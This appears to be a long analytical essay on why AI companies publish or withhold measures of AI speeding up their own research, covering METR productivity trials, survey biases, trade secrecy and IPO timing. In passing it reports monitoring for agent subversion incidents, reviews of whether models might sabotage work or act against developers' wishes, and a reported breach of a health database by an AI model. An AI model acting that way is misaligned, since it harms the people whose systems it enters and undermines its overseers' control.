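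They describe cost in words and give no staff hours, but rough assumptions give a sense of scale. If 130 people each spend 15 minutes on a survey, the total is about 33 hours, less than one person's working week. Checking 200 samples of AI's work at an hour each would take one person five weeks each quarter. A controlled trial takes longer, and METR has run two.

### What happened when METR tried to measure uplift

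*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced programmers working on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average.

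Each programmer listed real tasks from their work, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the task before the coin flip, AI couldn't improve the results by producing wordier code or splitting one job into several. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

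Over 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. When they could use AI, the programmers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would therefore have recorded a large gain, even though the work took longer.

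The slowdown is out of date because the models tested are several generations old. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with their projects, and the projects' size and maturity, contributed to it. They thought that even then, AI might have made work on a small new project much faster. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between the programmers' impressions and their measured times still matters, because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of staff describing their own work.

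A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones took part, and the data covers more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals, or ranges of plausible values, ran from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

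METR considers even these estimates unreliable because some people and tasks were missing from the study. More programmers than before declined to take part, since they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Among those it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

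Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two more that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the eight, the trial will show a time saving of 10%. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. For this reason METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that programmers in early 2026 were getting more from AI than those in its first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis posted on a forum, tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks and arrived at a speedup of about 20%, but with assumptions chosen to lean towards a high answer.

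Trials like these also get more expensive as AI improves, because participants have to do half the tasks without it. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 8 without, each task in the no-AI group takes 6 extra hours, and a hundred such tasks take 600. METR is considering other designs, such as shorter trials with higher pay, or having each person work entirely with or without AI. The second design would make it harder for people to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

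### Cheaper evidence and its errors

Surveys avoid most of this expense. METR (2026) calls them cheap and straightforward to run inside major AI companies. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers and paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each, for a total of roughly $49,000.

The survey distinguished between gains in speed, meaning how much faster someone completes a set of tasks because of AI, and gains in value, meaning how much more useful their work is as a whole. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but if the dashboard matters little to the project, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on how METR worded the question.

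Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had results METR could see publicly, and it was confident that both were overstating. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and put the question to managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more accurately than the staff doing the work. It also recommends adequate samples. Anthropic's surveys for the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards had fewer than 20 respondents each.

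Agent logs take even less effort to collect, because agents produce them whether or not anyone plans to study them. In another prototype from METR (2026), a researcher took 5,305 logs from seven colleagues and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimated times were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the colleagues had actually spent.

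The researcher treats those figures as soft upper bounds because people use AI where they expect it to help, and the logs leave out the rest of their day. Some of the work also wouldn't have happened without AI. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight code changes by one person. The language model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human ones, but the researcher had only 34 human estimates to compare them with.

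An upper bound is still useful when the exact figure is unknown. If a similar study at an AI company found an upper bound of 1.5 for its heaviest users, outsiders could rule out a tenfold uplift there.

### From faster coding to faster research

Even with an accurate figure for coding, outsiders would have to work out what it means for research as a whole. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it five times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now needs 60 hours for everything else and 40/5 = 8 hours for coding. The whole project becomes

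1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) ≈ 1.47

times faster. If coding took no time at all, the project would still need 60 hours, so it can never be more than 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times faster however good AI gets at coding.

Limited compute may lower this further, as it could at Larch. If the team's share of the cluster allows only 20% more experiments, the team will run 20% more, not 47%. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that compute and cognitive labour are complements in frontier experiments, so adding more of one helps less without more of the other.

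The result also depends heavily on coding taking 40% of the team's time. If it takes 20%, the same fivefold improvement makes the project only 1.19 times faster, and if it takes 70%, 2.27 times faster.

The result also depends on whether coding's share of work time is measured before or after AI arrives. In the example, coding falls from 40 hours in 100 to 8 hours in 68, or about 12% of the team's time. An analyst who put that 12% into the formula would get 1.10 instead of 1.47. METR gives an example that uses the share after AI arrives. A researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding with AI at four times the usual speed, and the other four in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours, so she works 2.5 times as fast. If coding had instead taken half her time before AI arrived, the same fourfold speedup would have made her only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) =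 1.6 times as fast. So if a company says that coding is half the work and AI has made it four times as fast, the overall speedup could be either 2.5 or 1.6.

This ambiguity supports OpenAI's complaint that figures that are easy to produce are hard to interpret. But a company could remove much of the ambiguity by also publishing how its researchers divide their time and when it measured this. Chan and colleagues rate such disclosure as moderately feasible.

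### Whether cost explains the gaps

Companies already collect much of the necessary data for other purposes. Chan and colleagues expect that frontier companies track compute closely to manage costs and plan capacity, and they note that companies track research spending for budgets and tax. Anthropic's security monitoring, as Mint describes it, already covers every agent action, so counting subversion incidents there would require defining them and sorting records more than adding new equipment. OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, twenty months before it published the trend.

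The detailed releases of 2026 also suggest that companies can afford to produce new measures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built its automation index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic published the index on 17 September, so sampling and rating took no more than about eleven weeks, though designing the index may have taken longer.

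If Claude had used $100 of inference on each of the 542 categories, the total cost would have been about $54,000. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of participants' time, which comes to about $74,000 at $150 an hour. These sums exclude the salaries of the people who designed the work, but both are small for a frontier company. At API prices, a single researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile of agent use would use $74,000 of inference in eleven days.

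Anthropic is also unlikely to have promised to publish its new measures regularly if they were prohibitively expensive. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI has promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and has released six. These reports come close to the count of subversion incidents that Chan and colleagues rate low to moderate for feasibility, though six selected reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

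Smaller developers have a stronger case that they lack the resources to produce the figures. A company with 50 researchers would need almost as much work to design an index as Anthropic did, and it has fewer people to spare. Shared tools reduce that work. Epoch AI has published its list of research tasks for anyone to use, and OpenAI used it to classify its agents' work.

Producing a number takes less work than showing that it is right. If engineers at Anthropic spent an hour checking each of the 542 categories, the check would take about 540 hours, or more than three months of one person's time. They might have to repeat it whenever the company changed its tools or the Claude model that does the rating. A frontier company has the resources for that, but it would have to take experienced engineers away from research, because few other people could judge the work.

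Some of the difficulty of measuring uplift and acceleration will remain however much a company spends. To know how much AI has sped up its research, a company would need to know how fast its models would have improved without AI, which it cannot observe. It can combine surveys, logs and small trials to narrow the range of plausible values. A company can therefore fairly say that it cannot measure the exact figure, but it has much less reason to say that it cannot produce an estimate that is honest about its uncertainty.

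If cost and uncertainty were the main reasons companies don't publish figures, they would mostly publish the ones that are cheap to collect and well understood. Some disclosures fit this pattern: several companies report the share of code written by AI, which is cheap to collect, while defect rates in AI's work are expensive to collect and hard to find anywhere. But Anthropic published an eightfold rise in code per engineer even though it says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

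Cost also doesn't explain well why simple figures are missing. Chan and colleagues give compute's share of research spending their highest feasibility rating and describe separating it from labour as "straightforward accounting". OpenAI's September post doesn't give that share, the number of researchers on each team, or a list of what agents may do without approval. Press accounts of Anthropic's index don't mention them either. A company that already has these records only needs to compile and check them, so if it still doesn't publish them, it either sees no benefit in doing so or expects some harm to itself. Chan and colleagues rate every one of these figures as at least moderately sensitive.

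## The view that publishing would help competitors

A company may withhold a figure it has because a rival could use it. Anthropic gave this reason in November 2026, when METR published its assessment of research at the company with much of the evidence redacted. METR quotes the company describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

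Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic shouldn't share exactly what is driving the speedup, because the information is commercially sensitive and because sharing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

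### Two arguments for secrecy

The commercial argument is that much of the time and money spent on research goes on ideas that don't work, so publishing what does work would let competitors skip the failures. Suppose a company has ten ideas for organising its agents, only one is good, and each takes a month to test. If the company tries them in random order, finding the good one takes five and a half months on average. A rival that has read about it needs only the month it takes to set it up. Rivals can buy similar chips and test released models, but they can't watch how another company's researchers work.

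A head start on research methods is worth more when AI is speeding up AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If publication let a rival adopt the same methods six months sooner, the rival would make about a year's worth of progress at the old pace in those six months.

According to the safety argument, that extra half-year of progress is dangerous because everyone else would have less time to test the rival's models and prepare for them. McCandlish says that helping others go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. A company with no interest in profit could make the same argument. The safety argument is also consistent with the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly.

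The public has less reason to care about the commercial harm than about the safety harm. If rivals catch up, Anthropic and its investors lose, but customers may get better or cheaper models. Publishing can still harm the public indirectly, since companies may invest less in better methods if others can copy them at once. The safety harm would affect everybody, so it is the better reason for a government to tolerate secrecy.

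But McCandlish's argument covers only part of what is missing. He objects to revealing the causes of the speedup. He calls its size one of the most important questions in AI safety, because it determines how quickly the risks grow, and Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of it. Even the estimate could help rivals a little. A company unsure whether to invest in research agents now knows that another developer's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and that METR thinks AI is probably the main reason.

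### What a rival could do with each kind of data

A company can make a figure less useful to rivals by rounding it, publishing it late, or reporting it to a third party that publishes only an industry-wide number. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR raised this last option but doubts that it would give companies real anonymity, because there are so few of them that people could guess.

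An average published by a third party can sometimes reveal one company's exact figure. Suppose OpenAI rated its research on the same scale as Anthropic, and a third party announced that AI leads an average of 30% of the work at the two companies. Anthropic has already published its own figure of 26%, so anyone could calculate that OpenAI's was 34%. If four companies took part, each could still calculate the average of the other three.

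Companies can pool information through an outsider without reducing it to averages. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a single public report on the risks from agents inside all four companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report examined whether agents might act against their developers' wishes, not the speed of research, but it shows that competitors will trust the same outsider with sensitive access.

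**Agent workflows** are the most useful thing a rival could get. They include the instructions and tools a company gives its agents, how it divides work among them and how it catches their mistakes. A competitor with good models of its own could copy much of this quickly. Publishing a less precise version wouldn't help, because the public would learn very little from a description too vague to copy. Yet companies publish some of this material when they have a product to sell. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication describing how new data scientists give Claude Code the entire codebase to learn their way around it, and how security engineers use the tool to resolve certain problems three times as fast.

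Algorithmic efficiency gains let a company reach the same score with less compute. If a company published the size of its gains, a rival could tell whether it was missing something. A rival whose compute needs halved in a year, while the company's fell to a quarter, would know there were improvements worth another factor of two to find. It wouldn't know where to look unless the company also said how much of the gain came from each source, such as better data or changes to reinforcement learning. That breakdown is close to the roadmap McCandlish describes.

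**The compute split** is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, running agents and serving customers. If the training share jumped from 30% to 60% in one quarter, a rival might expect a major new model and bring forward its own release. A year later the same figure would be much less useful to the rival, because the model would probably be out by then.

Rounding only partly hides how a company splits its compute among models, because readers can combine figures. The percentages OpenAI gave for the compute it moved away from its Astra-class models were enough to reveal those models' original share, roughly a quarter. If OpenAI had said that their allocation fell by about 60%, that the allocation to other models rose by 15 to 20%, and that this increase offset about 85% of the loss, a reader could still have put the original share between about 23% and 28%. Companies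 therefore have a reasonable case for reviewing a set of figures together before releasing any of them.

Publishing benchmark scores for unreleased models would show a rival how far behind it is. The rival might then rush its next release and cut testing, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal benchmark score on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. A fixed schedule would also keep the publication date from revealing when the next model is coming.

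Anthropic has already let METR publish a coarse account of three recent unreleased models, only weeks after the last training run. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report refers to the models by codename and gives the months in which their training runs finished, the latest being September to October. The report also says that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

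**Headcount** is harder for a competitor to use. It could guess a company's plans from which teams were growing, but it can already learn a lot from job advertisements and professional networking sites. A yearly total rounded to the nearest hundred would add very little. Data on individuals is more sensitive. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes the attribution of progress to specific staff. A competitor could use that to decide whom to recruit, and the staff might not want it published either.

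The share of code written by AI, which Google and Anthropic both publish, would be almost useless to a rival, which can see in its own codebase how much code agents can write. Cotra thinks a better figure would be the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A rival might learn from it how far another company is willing to go without human review, but outsiders interested in oversight want the figure mainly for the same information.

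Intervention rates would be useful to a competitor if the company broke them down by task. If a table showed that agents need help with 5% of data pipeline repairs but 70% of experiment designs, a competitor would know to delegate the repairs first. It couldn't learn this from one overall rate, which depends on the mix of tasks.

The table below gives rough judgements of how much of the harm each precaution would remove. The judgements are based on the uses described above, because no company has published a test of how much its figures help competitors.

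| Kind of data | Rounding | Delay | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workflows | None | Much, as tools change | None, since methods can't be averaged |
| Size of efficiency gains | Some | Much | Some |
| Causes of efficiency gains | None | Some, as rivals find them too | Little |
| Compute split | Some | Most, once the next model is out | Some |
| Unreleased model scores | Some | Most, once the model is out | Some |
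| Total headcount | Most | Most | Hardly needed |
| Share of code | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Hardly needed |
| Overall intervention rate | Most | Most | Hardly needed |

The safety argument against publishing applies mainly to workflows and the causes of efficiency gains. It might also cover scores that could provoke a race, but it's hard to see how publishing a rounded headcount would help anyone build a more dangerous model.

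### Trade secrets in other industries

Every company would like to keep some things from its competitors. To find out whether this affects what companies publish, economists have studied changes in US trade-secret law that altered the value of secrecy for some companies but not others.

In their 2018 paper *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, Li, Lin and Zhang studied a legal rule called the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Under this rule, a court can stop an employee who knows trade secrets from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead her to use them, even if she hasn't taken documents or threatened to reveal anything. State courts adopted the doctrine at different times, so Li, Lin and Zhang could compare companies in adopting states with companies elsewhere, before and after each change.

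After a state adopted the doctrine, its companies disclosed less about who their customers were. Competitors can use that information to try to win those customers. This drop in disclosure makes sense if companies work harder to keep a secret when departing staff are less likely to take it with them.

Stephen Glaeser's 2018 paper, *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, looked at companies' reliance on secrecy more directly. He measured it from what companies wrote in their annual reports and from their later patents. He also used the dates when different states passed the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which gave secrets more legal protection. Companies that began to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and became less transparent overall, although they voluntarily published more information of other kinds.

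Both studies support the view that companies withhold more when secrets matter more, so their stated reason is at least sometimes sincere. But the studies measure average behaviour among ordinary companies, mostly on topics such as customers and finances, so they can't show whether a particular AI company needs to hide a particular figure. Glaeser's result resembles what AI companies do, which is to publish the share of code written by AI and say little about what makes their research faster. However, a company that only wanted good publicity could do the same.

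Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, where courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine and the law voids most agreements that would stop staff from joining a competitor. If companies disclose less when their staff can't leave for a rival, AI companies in California should have less reason to keep quiet.

### How well the argument stands up

OpenAI has published some figures that one might have expected it to keep secret. It revealed that its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, which a rival could take as a target. A company that gave 1,000 researchers that much for 250 working days would spend $150 million at API prices. OpenAI also moved compute between models and, within about a month, described how it had done so.

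How sensitive a figure is depends on how a company presents it. OpenAI gave a median and some percentages, but not its total spending or total number of processors. A company could reply that it released such figures because they were harmless, and that their release doesn't show the rest would be harmless too. That is partly right, but a company that won't give compute's share of its research spending should explain why a rounded percentage from last year would reveal too much.

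Secrets can also get out without being published. A researcher who changes employer can't lawfully take confidential files or reveal trade secrets, but she will remember which general approaches failed. Some people do take files. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. Prosecutors alleged he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

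Secrecy still has some value even though competitors can learn methods by hiring researchers or stealing files. These leaks are slow and incomplete, and they reach one competitor at a time, whereas a published report reaches all of them at once. But leaks do strengthen the case for publishing late. If rivals usually learn of a method within a year, publishing it after a year gives them little, while the public learns something it wouldn't otherwise know. Nobody outside the companies knows how long a method usually stays secret, and the companies may not know either.

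Outsiders can't check a claim that information is commercially sensitive without seeing the information, so a company could make that claim about a figure that is only embarrassing. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in the same month that McCandlish made his statement, so it had several reasons to be careful about what it made public. This doesn't show that his reasons were insincere, but readers of the public version can't find out whether they were.

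A reviewer whom both sides trust can say that a company has removed too much without repeating what it removed. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

Outside review only works for information that the company shows the reviewer. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on. Anthropic's argument still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers may not notice such an omission, because it doesn't leave a visible gap as a redaction does. In the later assessment, according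 to thezvi's quotations, Anthropic also withheld from METR itself a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

McCandlish's answer is to give reviewers more access, which he says gives them a clearer picture. He also says METR's work shows why evaluators are a good idea. We would expect Anthropic to take this position if it is worried about competitors, because METR doesn't build rival models and can see the causes of the speedup without using them to compete. The access Anthropic gave METR is therefore good evidence that fear of rivals explains some of the gaps. The cost of collecting data can't explain why a company would share data it already had and then remove it from the public version. Thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if the report would not have been released otherwise.

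Cotra doubts that confidential access can replace publication. As Mogensen and Stockton report, she was considering a proposal for companies to give their data to a government agency that would keep it secret. She thinks public disclosure is probably more useful, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and need open scientific discussion to interpret them. A small agency without enough technical staff might misread the data or take too long to analyze it. If it did warn of a danger, people who couldn't see the evidence might not believe the warning. She compares this to governments trying to contain COVID-19 when only they could see the key epidemiological data.

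Her objection is weaker for the details of an agent workflow than for measures of speed and oversight. A dozen experts could examine a workflow in confidence and report whether it included adequate human review. But they would be less likely than a large number of researchers to find an error in how a company calculates its acceleration, and the company could often publish that calculation without revealing the methods behind the result.

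Fear of rivals also can't easily explain why companies don't publish figures such as total research headcount or a regular overall intervention rate, since rounded figures would be of little use to competitors. Even if competitors could learn nothing from a high intervention rate, a company would have reason to withhold it, because it might put off customers who are considering the same agents and might worry investors.

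## The view that companies publish what suits them

The third explanation for the gaps is selective disclosure, which would include withholding a high intervention rate to keep investors calm. Critics of the companies see a financial motive for it, since a company raising money gains if investors believe AI is building AI.

### What the belief is worth

In the summer of 2026, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement is a "key part of the investment thesis", according to The Information. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* adds that he admitted AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far". Google's parent, Alphabet, had just spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter and posted its first negative quarterly free cash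 flow. If current revenue can't justify that spending, investors need another reason to accept it, and Sekhon offered AI that improves itself. He also warned of an "air pocket", in which companies spend the money and the revenue never arrives.

A small change in investors' beliefs can add a lot to a company's value. Suppose investors think a company has a 10% chance of fully automating its research, and would value it at $10.5 trillion if it succeeds and $0.5 trillion if it doesn't. It is then worth 0.1 × 10.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = $1.5 trillion. If a blog post persuades them that the chance is 11%, its value rises by $100 billion, or about 7%.

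Anthropic's fully diluted value was also about $1.5 trillion at the price it set for its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion for its new shares. Selling the same shares at a 7% higher price would have raised over $5 billion more.

Anthropic's co-founders had less to gain than other employees from a brief burst of investor enthusiasm. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, but the co-founders faced restrictions lasting up to a year. An exaggeration exposed within months could therefore lose the co-founders more money than it made them.

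Some investors pay directly for the idea of self-improvement. Alphabet's venture arm, GV, co-led a $650 million funding round for the start-up Recursive Superintelligence at a valuation of $4.65 billion. In *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV sums up its reasoning as "AI is code, and now AI can code".

Critics have made different charges against Anthropic. The Miami Herald wrote of the company's June post that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School objected that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that safety might not keep up. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that alarming claims would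 win Anthropic rules that hurt its competitors.

Some marketing claims certainly go beyond the available evidence. In March 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" and claimed that the model had handled a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research. Tom's Hardware points out that the supporting benchmarks were internal and that nobody had replicated them.

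Yet the underlying activity is real. Toner and colleagues concluded from private conversations, including some at the CSET workshop, that heavy use of AI inside the companies is "not merely marketing hype". One successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Private remarks do little to raise a company's share price, so this is decent evidence that the companies aren't inventing the trend, though they could still be selective about which parts of it they disclose.

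### Releases beside fundraising

Suspicion about timing is easy to understand because Anthropic's disclosures came while it was preparing to go public. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported in December that the company had hired a law firm to begin preparing for an IPO. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic described early signs of AI speeding up AI research in an agenda that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion about three weeks later and submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) confirms. Fortune (2026) reported the post's figures on AI-written code alongside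 the news that the company was preparing to go public.

The table sets the main releases beside the nearest financial event.

| Date | Release | Nearest financial event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google: over a quarter of new code is AI-generated | Pichai gave the figure on Alphabet's earnings call |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: extra safeguards once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic closed a funding round at $61.5 billion that month |
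| April 2025 | Microsoft: perhaps 20–30% of code | Microsoft reported quarterly results the next day |
| Autumn 2025 | Google: 50% of new code | Alphabet reported third-quarter results in October |
| April 2026 | Google: 75% of new code | Alphabet's first-quarter results, late April |
| 7 May 2026 | Anthropic: early signs of AI speeding up AI research | $65 billion funding round about three weeks later |
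| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic: *When AI builds itself* | Confidential draft prospectus three days earlier |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI: *Research acceleration* | OpenAI's own confidential draft, in June |
| 17 September 2026 | Anthropic: automation index | Public prospectus 39 days later |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic: amended prospectus with a new warning about acceleration | Share price set 16 days later |
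| November 2026 | METR: redacted assessment of Anthropic | Shares began trading on 19 November |

The timing of a release cannot prove motive, because these companies have so many financial events that most releases will fall near one. Alphabet holds four earnings calls a year, so a date picked at random has about a 32% chance of falling within two weeks of a call (4 × 29/365). Anthropic's share offering was in progress for 171 days, from 1 June to 19 November, so anything the company published in that time coincided with the offering.

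The disclosures came in the same months as safety incidents and policy campaigns. In the June post, Anthropic also asked the world to preserve the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Its September index came out five days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, and OpenAI's post came a month after the company restricted its Astra model over possible cyber capabilities. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) also mentions a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database. A company could have picked the same dates to impress investors, to influence lawmakers or to answer worried critics.

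The two companies with the most detailed measurements, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both filed confidential drafts for share offerings in June, which fits the critics' account. But SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its own offering that month, and no comparable set of measurements from xAI is known. An approaching share sale evidently doesn't force a company to publish automation figures, although the comparison is weaker because SpaceX also had a rocket business to offer investors.

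### What a company may publish before selling shares

US securities law restricts publicity around a share offering, so some silences could have a legal cause. A company may not offer its shares to the public until it publicly files its registration statement (the S-1 form that contains the prospectus). Regulators count publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company may make written offers only through the prospectus and a few related documents, and it can't complete sales until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declares the registration effective. A confidential draft doesn't count as a public filing, so for Anthropic the strictest period lasted until 26 October.

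Anthropic's notice of 1 June shows how little a company can safely say about the offering itself. Anthropic (2026) announced the draft and cited Rule 135, which permits such notices. It said it hadn't set the number of shares or the price, and it gave no reason to buy them.

The rules are less strict about ordinary publications. Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them spreading further in those 30 days. Anthropic's index came out early enough to qualify. Rule 169 protects factual business information of a kind the company regularly releases to people such as customers, but it doesn't cover forecasts, such as a prediction about when AI will design its own successor. A count of active agents, published every quarter for a year, would fit that rule better than a first-ever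 index.

A company near an offering therefore has a legal reason to repeat familiar figures and avoid new ones. For example, Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* before the company's 2004 offering, and when the magazine published it during the restricted period, Google had to add the text to its prospectus.

The drafts stay secret only temporarily. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic announced its price range on 10 November, 15 days after the public filing. Once the drafts are public, anyone can compare them to see which statements about automated research the company added, softened or removed during the SEC's review.

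Quiet-period rules explain some caution in wording, but not much of the missing data. Anthropic and OpenAI both published extensive figures while they had confidential draft filings with the SEC. Alphabet has been public since Google's IPO, so a quiet period doesn't explain why Google discloses so little beyond its share of AI-written code.

### What Anthropic told investors

If Anthropic were using automation mainly to sell shares, we might expect its prospectus to be more enthusiastic than anything else it wrote, and parts of it are. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by thezvi, identifies "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't get there. That is a stronger commercial claim than anything in the September index, which measured how far automation had gone but didn't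 present it as necessary for the company's survival.

But Anthropic presents the same development as a danger. The filing of 26 October devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, the section on what could hurt shareholders. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the warning that AI-assisted research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News adds that models might pass flaws on to their successors, and that these would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

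Readers disagreed about the tone of Anthropic's filing. Wang and Soni, who had seen a September draft, noted that few if any public companies had warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Thezvi thought the filing played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. They were judging it by different standards. Anthropic looks remarkably frank beside SpaceX, which gave risk factors 38 pages, but more restrained beside its own essays.

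The most revealing passage about automation came in an amendment to the filing on 2 November. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates it into Chinese. Anthropic disclosed that it had previously failed to notice in time that its research had sped up substantially, and that this could happen again. It also warned that, judging by internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models, it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for what it must do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic judged that no existing model had reached that level, but it was still assessing the underlying data.

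凤凰网 mentions the sceptical reading that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that a warning of imminent self-improvement is good advertising. This explains the forecast, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the company's admission that it failed to notice its own research speeding up, which gives investors little reason to pay more.

Anthropic also had a legal reason to include the admission. US courts have held that warning that something may happen can be misleading when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder suit proceed against Alphabet, which had warned of possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found in its social network, Google+. Once Anthropic knew it had missed an acceleration, it would have been risky to warn only that it might miss one.

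Anthropic's September draft gave investors less information about safety spending than the company had already given the public. The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, but Wang and Soni found no figure for what the work cost. Earlier that month, Anthropic had publicly disclosed what share of its research compute went to safety in one sample week, although that share isn't a budget.

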